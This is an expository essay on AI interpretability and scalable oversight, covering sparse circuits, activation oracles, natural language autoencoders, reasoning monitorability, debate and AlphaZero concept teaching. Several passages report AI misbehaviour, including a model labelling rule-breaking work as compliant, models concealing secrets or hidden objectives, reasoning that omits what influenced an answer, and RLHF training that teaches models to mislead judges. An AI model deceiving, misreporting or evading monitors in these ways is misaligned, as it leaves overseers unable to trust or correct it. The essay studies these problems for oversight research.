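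Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list. It gives each opening bracket a value, averages these values over the text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. But the average shrinks as the text gets longer. If each bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, the average for two brackets is 0.2 in a text of ten tokens and only 0.02 in a text of a hundred. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This successful prediction comes close to passing Weld's test of intelligibility. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

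The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even these circuits are not fully separate from the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which play no part in its task. The corresponding parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

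### How many single weights make sense

Circuits show what a few connections do on one task, but the same connection may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can cover a weight's role in all of the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". Then they put the weight back only where a rule applied and calculated

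recovery = (E₁ − E_f) / (E₁ − E₀)

where E₀ is the error of the intact model, E₁ the error without the weight, and E_f the error with the weight restored only where the rule applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it under the rule brings the error down to 2.02. The recovery is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. The researchers also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should achieve very little. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75 per cent of the effect, its opposite recovered at most 25 per cent, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

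About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a short description that held up reliably on fresh text, compared with 10 per cent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had one. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the weights that remain nonzero still have no such description. The descriptions that hold up also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

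### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect to narrow the gap, but they do not think sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones. For a given number of nonzero weights, making the network larger improved both its ability and its interpretability. However, the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear.

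The researchers therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained ordinary model and connected the two with bridges, which translate the activity at each stage of one model into activity for the other. A calculation can then start in one model and finish in the other, and these mixed calculations were trained to give nearly the same predictions as the ordinary model alone.

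To test the link, the researchers gave both models a text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of mark from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

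The sparse model could therefore serve as an intermediate technology for understanding the ordinary one. But two hand-picked signals are only preliminary evidence that the two models work alike. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that the same patterns of circuits recur in larger systems. They also suggest training a bridged model only on an important range of behaviour, such as deception, instead of everything the ordinary model can do. They acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case neither plan would achieve much.

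### What other interpretable designs cost

Researchers disagree about whether understandable designs have to perform worse. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that such designs typically fall behind ordinary models on large, complex tasks. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claims that the tradeoff comes only from how people have designed models so far, and reports understandable language models that perform as well as ordinary ones.

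How much performance is lost depends partly on how strict the design is. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) restrict how a model's attention heads exchange information. In a model with 29 million parameters, keeping the heads completely separate raised the prediction error by 8 per cent. Letting them exchange single numbers reduced the increase to 2.5 per cent. As in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, a few weak links between the parts were enough to recover most of the lost performance.

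*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model developed by Guide Labs. Most of the model is a conventional network, but its last step has to pass through a list of concepts. Guide Labs collected over 33,000 concepts and trained a system to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. Each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible next word, and an extra component covers whatever the list misses. For example, the word "judge" might get 3 points from a concept for courts, 1.2 from one for crime and 0.8 from the extra component, for a total of 5. Without the concept for courts, the score would be exactly 2.

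This last step is therefore as easy to read as the pneumonia model. But the sum does not show how the network detected that the text was about courts. That happens in an earlier calculation, which contains nearly all of the parameters, while the concept module contains only 4 per cent.

Guide Labs reports that the module causes a small loss that stays fixed as models get larger. It also says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests the model is efficient, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models differ in many other ways. The company's smaller experiments are better evidence of that effect because they compare models with and without the module, though no independent group appears to have repeated them.

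*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with a set of learned prototypes, each of which gathers information from across the text. Some of them came to stand for things people can name, such as "woman". Nobody has to supply or label the concepts, but people then have to work out what each prototype means.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several modular designs that send different languages to different parts of a network and reportedly perform better than ordinary models. However, knowing which part handles Finnish does not explain how it does so. So far, the more efficient designs tend to explain only one step or one division of labour, while sparse training, which exposes individual connections throughout the network, is by far the least efficient.

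### General ability from separate services

Developers can also divide AI at a much higher level. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. He proposes many separate services instead, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. The collection would be general because it would include services that develop new services. This resembles Shah's building-up procedure, except that people would not have to understand how each part works internally.

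Drexler accepts that networks may remain opaque, but argues that people can still know what a service is for and limit what it can do by restricting the information and resources it receives. A translation service that takes in one document, returns another and keeps no memory cannot spend money or access what its last customer wrote. People can know this without understanding how it translates. But the service might still mistranslate one unusual kind of contract, and knowing these limits would not help people detect the error.

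Even if people understand every service, they may not understand what the services do together. Suppose one shop's pricing service always charges 2 per cent less than a rival shop, and the rival's service always charges 5 per cent more than the first. Each rule is simple and seems reasonable. But every round of adjustments multiplies the rival's price by 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.029, so after 50 rounds it is more than four times as high. This is easy to calculate once somebody thinks of combining the two rules, but with thousands of services it is hard to know which combinations to check.

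A person's explanation of a service can also be simple and follow the usual standard, yet be inaccurate in ways that show up only when they connect the service to something else. While writing a small tool for Google's cloud service, Flint received an error code that by convention means "access forbidden". He spent some time trying to fix the login before discovering that the service also returned this code when a project did not exist yet.

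Flint's definition of a comprehensible artifact accounts for this problem. It requires the parts to be comprehensible and allows only a limited amount of extra construction to join them, because people have to understand the joints as well. People who understand each service therefore understand the whole system only if they also know how the services are connected, and if each service still behaves as described when its inputs come from other services instead of from people. A planning service, a purchasing service and a service that writes messages might each be harmless, yet together they could act much like the single agent that Drexler wants to avoid. He lists the conditions for preventing such behaviour as a topic for further study.

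## Using AI systems to explain other AI systems

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to work through each small circuit by hand, which is too slow to cover a large model. AI systems can do some of this work. A system that describes a network's activations in sentences can serve as an intermediate technology, because a person who can't follow the activations may still follow the sentences. Hubinger's amplified overseer depends on this kind of help. But the explaining system is usually a large neural network too, so people need a way to check its explanations that doesn't depend on trusting it.

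### Labelling one neuron at a time

In an early version of this idea, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation at each word and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. To check the description, the researchers had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone. A description scored well if the predictions rose and fell with the real activations.

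OpenAI published labels written by GPT-4 for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Larger models wrote better labels, and labels also scored higher when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its first attempt. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

A label can also score well and be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "not", and the test passages are film reviews in which "not" appears mostly in the bad ones. The label "unfavourable opinions" would predict the neuron's activity fairly well, but it would fail on a legal contract. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged their test can't separate what a neuron does from what merely correlates with it.

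*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels more strictly, checking whether a neuron responds to all texts about the concept in its label and to no others, and whether changing the neuron affects the model's handling of that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

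### Asking questions about a network's activity

A neuron's label describes its behaviour across many texts, but an investigator often wants to know what a model is representing at one moment. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and a question in ordinary English, then writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study.

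The oracle's prompt contains placeholder words, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's own activity at those positions. If h is the oracle's activity at a placeholder and v is the activation from the other model, the new activity is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, treated as an arrow. This stretches or shrinks v to the length of h before adding it. For example, if h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle receives an extra (6, 8).

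The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the activations. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, where models followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52 per cent.

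Despite the improvement, the oracle was still wrong about four times in five on the secret words. Nobody had trained it to express uncertainty, so it often answered even when it had little evidence. Later work found further problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. An investigator therefore can't conclude that a concept is absent just because the oracle doesn't mention it.

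The question can also suggest the answer. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible reply based on the idea in the question.

### Translating activity into prose and back

A natural language autoencoder works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction, ĥ, as close to h as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

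FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a system that always output the average would score 0 and one that made perfect reconstructions would score 1. If always outputting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer's output became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore started both copies with summaries written by Claude and penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carried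 most of the information.

The most convincing results are those the researchers could confirm in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations indicated that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and before any plausible clue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data. They later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, so the discovery stands even if the explanations were wrong in many details.

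AI-generated explanations of a model's activations are often wrong in their details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. An AI judge that saw only the autoencoders' explanations could answer simple classification questions about the original texts with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. But for each of the four models, the original texts contradicted or did not support more than 75 per cent of the claims in the explanations. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three wrong names.

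The 75 per cent figure probably overstates how often the explanations are wrong about the model. When Claude plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the word is in its activity but not yet in the text, so a judge comparing the explanation with the text would count a correct claim as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such a claim by replacing the rabbit in an explanation with a mouse, reconstructing the activity from both versions, and adding the difference to the model's activity. The model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, but the singer's three names cannot be defended in this way.

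More training doesn't reliably help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three models and saw unsupported claims increase as the reconstructions improved. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that scores on all its tests of usefulness improved early on, but that long training could make some of them worse. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by changing the method, which included giving it activations from several layers and positions.

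Šekrst and Geld explain that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the text only has to identify the activation. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point about people. A guest at a party can pick out a stranger as the man drinking a martini, and everyone will look at the right man even if his glass contains water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. A harder test is to compare an explanation with a description of the same activation that contains one false claim. The reconstruction score gives little reason to expect success on this test, because training rewards text for telling activations apart, whether or not its claims are true.

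For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes in the explanations and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. That makes the method a good source of hypotheses, but someone still has to test them.

### Explanation as a conversation

All the tools so far treat the model as an object to examine. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should take part in the explanation, as a teacher does. In this proposal, the model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying a point the user didn't know to ask about. The explanation develops over many turns, and the model keeps an estimate of what the user knows and misunderstands while the user builds up an understanding of the model.

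The method therefore uses the user's side of the conversation as well as the questions to produce an explanation fitted to that user. For example, a doctor who already knows log odds can skip the lesson on them that another doctor needs. Kim and colleagues especially want the method to teach people concepts that only the model has.

When a model explains itself to a user in conversation, one suggested check is to ask the user to predict the model's behaviour on new cases. Suppose a user predicts 60 per cent of a model's refusals before a conversation and 85 per cent after it. If another user reaches 80 per cent by reading a written guide for the same length of time, the conversation has added only five points over the guide. Someone other than the model should choose the test cases, because a model that chose them could teach the user only those cases. Even then the experiment would be hard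 to repeat, since every user steers the conversation differently.

The method's obvious weakness is that it depends on a cooperative teacher. A deceptive model could use its knowledge of the user to mislead them more effectively, and Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not be suitable for such models. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the model directly. They also accept that their approach gives less complete explanations. A conversation covers only what the participants bring up, so it may miss an important behaviour, whereas a researcher tracing circuits aims to account for everything.

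Kim and colleagues reply that most advanced models don't yet show severe and consistent deception, so people should use this period to catch up. They also imagine researchers questioning a model while changing its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what researchers could see inside it. They answer the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine by saying that the model can write a summary at the end, which people can check and improve.

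The first reply has weakened since 2025. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview before its release, researchers found a case in which the model broke a rule about how to do a task and labeled its work as compliant. The second reply is more promising, but like the proposal's other examples, it is a thought experiment. It also brings back the problem of reading the model's internals correctly.

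Even an honest model may be unable to explain itself. Kim and colleagues note that models often don't know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can rarely state the grammar they use. The researchers hope that a user's questions can help both the user and the model find out. For that to work, the user has to test the model's answers on new inputs.

### Reading a model's own reasoning

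Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to collect, and a person or a second AI system can search it for signs of problems. A model's reasoning is monitorable to the extent that it helps them detect the behaviour they are looking for, even if it isn't a complete account of how the model works.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by putting a hint in the question, confirming that the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. A reader who took the reasoning as a full explanation would usually have missed the hint's influence. The rate differs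 between models, so developers need to measure monitorability again for each new model rather than assume that a check will work as well as it did on the last one.

Tools that read activations might cover part of the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect that it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, their autoencoder indicated such a suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those the model never wrote about it. The rate generally fell when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that registered only that a prompt looked artificial would behave the same way. The experiment shows that the model's activity differs between tests and ordinary use, but calling this difference a belief goes beyond the evidence.

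### Solutions that a weaker system can check

People often don't need to know how a model reached an answer if they can check that the answer is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave a strong model school mathematics problems and trained it to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. The weaker model, the verifier, received a problem and a solution and estimated whether the solution was correct.

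The strong model, the prover, had two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a sneaky prover, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles, using the known answers. Styles that made mistakes easy to hide therefore became less convincing over time, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that left less room for doubt.

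The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People made nearly twice as many mistakes checking a model's solutions after it was trained only to get the right answer as they had before. As training with the game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the models weren't trained on human judgments. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately.

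The helpful prover, which was trained to produce checkable solutions, gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correctness. To use invented numbers, if training for correctness alone raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, training for checkable solutions raises it to about 70. Dividing the work between two models might avoid this loss. The first would look for the right answer by any method, and the second would rewrite the solution so that a weaker system could check it. The rewritten solution would have to be checkable on its own, because it might have little in common with how the first model reached the answer.

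That last point also applies to the original game. A checkable solution explains why an answer is correct, not why the model produced it. In mathematics that is usually enough, but a rejected loan applicant could not learn from such an explanation whether the bank's system had used the stated reasons. The game also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier. School mathematics has plenty of these, but the questions where people most need help have no known answers.

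### Checking a large task in small pieces

Some answers are too long for one person to check, even when a model writes them clearly. Recursive decomposition divides the task into pieces small enough to check. OpenAI tried this with whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. People could judge each step without reading the book by comparing a summary with the passages or summaries it was based on.

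The finished summaries were often poor. People who had read the books gave only 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, about the level of an average human summary, and about 15 per cent a score of 5. Many summaries read like lists of events and missed what connected them into a story. A detail in chapter 2 may not look important until chapter 30, after someone has already approved a summary that omits it.

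Small losses also add up. Suppose an explanation passes through five stages: one tool finds features, another labels them, a third groups them, a fourth writes a summary, and a person reads it. If each stage independently preserves 95 per cent of what matters, the share that reaches the person's understanding is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So about 23 per cent is lost, although each stage looks good by itself. To keep 95 per cent overall, each stage would have to preserve about 99 per cent. With a hundred stages that each preserve 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would remain.

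Independence is a strong assumption. If all five stages lose the same 5 per cent of the original, the reader still gets 95 per cent, but if each loses a different 5 per cent, only 75 per cent is left. The first case preserves more but may be worse in practice, because stages that use similar AI models may all overlook the same kind of thing, and comparing the stages with each other would not reveal it. Comparing the final explanation directly with the original system can reveal both kinds of loss, which is why the ratings from people who had read the books were so useful.

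*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. Debate reduces the number of pieces anyone has to check. If one debater's argument has a thousand steps, the other can point to the section with the mistake, then to the part of that section containing it, and finally to a single step that the judge can check alone. The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

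Experiments with people have been encouraging on some tasks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and AI judges 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent. But the debaters' advantage was access to the text, which they could quote to settle disputes. Judges may find it much harder to deal with debaters whose advantage is in reasoning ability, because quotations cannot settle those disputes.

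Beth Barnes and Christiano found a more basic difficulty when they studied debates between people, which they described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but if she has to name a faulty step, she has one chance in a hundred of picking it. The judge will probably examine a sound step and conclude that the argument holds. Letting her win without naming a step doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest debater could then reject any long, correct argument.

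*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. The prover still breaks the claim into steps, but the other debater, the estimator, no longer has to find the mistake and only assigns each step a probability. In the example, the estimator can give each of the hundred steps 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. To defend the conclusion, the prover has to choose a step and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that step. A prover who can't tell the good steps from the bad one has no reliable way to do this.

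Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than the opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The hundred-step argument fails this condition, since raising each step's probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the overall probability from 37 to about 90 per cent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover arguments of that form, even correct ones. The method is better suited to conclusions with several separate lines of support than to those that depend on one long chain. The proof also assumes idealised debaters and a judge who handles the small steps correctly.

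### Persuasion, and tests with known answers

Judges don't always handle small steps correctly, and training can make this worse. If people reward explanations that satisfy them, training reinforces convincing errors as much as convincing correct explanations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, a standard method, and asked people to judge the answers in limited time. The models became better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming.

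Errors in an explanation of a model's internals are even easier to miss, since most readers have nothing to compare the explanation with. Researchers can get around this by building a model about which they already know something important. Chris Olah's group at OpenAI used what *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to find out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Researchers can then check whether the resulting explanation identifies the change, however eloquent it is.

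Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more elaborate game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal this. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. AI investigators with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the researchers had placed the natural language autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. At a later layer, it picked up some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

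A fair test of an explaining tool also includes models without hidden objectives. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that the tool reports one in 90 per cent of those models and in 5 per cent of the others. It will make 9 correct reports and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its reports will be right. A tool that always produces a plausible story will do well on the ten models and badly on the rest, but a test using only models with hidden objectives wouldn't reveal the false reports.

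Success with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's model Gemma kept misstating the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return, because of the names of the code's two inputs. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

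The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI system to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. This is close to Weld's test of intelligibility. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's texts included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change had an effect.

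The comparison was demanding because the predictors were capable models that already had the full conversation. But most people who would use these tools are in the same situation. The tools currently seem better at revealing a hidden topic than at explaining why a model did something, so an investigator who gets a lead from one should still test it by changing the prompt.

If developers use an explaining tool's output as a training objective, the tool's earlier results in auditing games are weak evidence of how well it works on the new model, because training will have favoured models that score well on that tool. The developers would need to keep a different tool out of training for the final check.

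## Teaching people in stages what an AI system knows

Even an accurate explanation won't help a reader who lacks a concept it uses. If the concept is far from anything she knows, she may have to learn several others first.

### The next thing a person can learn

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable classmate. Lessons are most useful within this zone. An easier task teaches the learner little, and on a much harder one she can only copy the teacher. The zone moves as she learns, so a teacher can lead her to an advanced concept through intermediate ones, each slightly harder than the last.

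The pneumonia graphs use log odds, which a doctor who is used to probabilities can learn in stages. She can first learn to turn probabilities into odds, so that 0.8 becomes 4 to 1, then practise updating the odds with new evidence, and only then move on to the logarithmic scale. Each stage has its own exercises, so if she gets stuck, the teacher knows which stage to repeat.

Statisticians worked out log odds long ago, and any teacher can look up the steps. No textbook covers a machine-unique concept, so somebody has to find both the concept and a way to teach it. The teacher also has to know the learner's zone, which is one reason agentic interpretability has the model keep an estimate of what its user knows.

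### Learning from a model instead of letting it act

Chris Olah has proposed training some AI systems mainly so that people can learn from them. In this approach, which he calls microscope AI, developers train a model to predict data, and researchers then examine its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. People can use this knowledge to decide what to do, so the model never has to act. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* contrasts this with how most people use Google Translate: they want its translations, while a linguist using microscope AI would want access to everything the system has implicitly learned about language.

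The approach is attractive for safety because a model that only makes predictions can't spend money or send messages on its own. But Olah agrees that systems that act will probably be more competitive, and most of his hopes for interpretability lie elsewhere. He thinks developers might manage with microscopes for some time if the tools became very good and the leading group were far ahead of the rest. A microscope's usefulness also depends on how much people can learn from it. At the far end of Olah's curve, where a model's concepts become alien, researchers would have to master those concepts before they could use the knowledge.

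### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

A study of chess has tried the whole process, from finding concepts inside a network to teaching them to experts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure then explores the most promising continuations. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. People and AlphaZero therefore share some concepts, and a teacher can start from those.

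In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move. The better move there probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

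From each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, the activations should contain more of it along that line than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore look for the v whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring plus and minus signs, while satisfying

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A list of zeros would satisfy every inequality, so the calculation also has to rule that out, for example by requiring the preferred line to lead by at least 1.

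Suppose a network has only two activations. After one move, the preferred line is 2 higher than the rejected one on the first activation and 1 higher on the second. After two moves, it is 2 higher on the first and 1 lower on the second. The smallest v that gives a lead of 1 both times is (0.5, 0). It puts weight only on the first activation, which is higher for the preferred line both times, and none on the second, whose difference changes sign. Finding v is a convex optimization problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

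The researchers added inequalities for rejected lines that branch off later, which makes it harder for an accidental pattern to fit. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. But each v comes from a single starting position, so it may describe a familiar idea or something that never occurs again.

Schut and colleagues first removed concepts that they could not teach to another AI system, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same vector v satisfied the inequalities. For the student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they show, students trained on a concept's own positions improved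 much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Choosing the latest version that still lacks a concept is a simple way to find a student that is almost ready to learn it.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each group. They then tried to rebuild v from a limited number of directions in each set. If v̂ₕ is the best approximation from the human games and v̂ₐ the best from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

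‖v − v̂ₕ‖² − ‖v − v̂ₐ‖²

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

This test covers games rather than players' knowledge, so it can miss a plan that a grandmaster understands but rarely gets to use. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may combine ideas that players already know from other positions.

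### What four grandmasters learned

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the players tried to find the best continuation in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers never labelled the concepts for the players.

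| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes given here are calculated from the puzzle counts. Schut and colleagues report the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it.

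One concept was to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's position and exploit it much later. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, which tempted the opponent to advance a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The advanced pawn left the enemy king exposed, which let AlphaZero later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop with no immediate gain. The player called a similar idea in another puzzle "not natural", but improved from solving none of this concept's four puzzles to solving two.

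Another concept was to value space and active pieces over material. A player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one, rejecting a pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move and stay ahead in material. AlphaZero had also analyzed that reply but evaluated the rook as badly placed.

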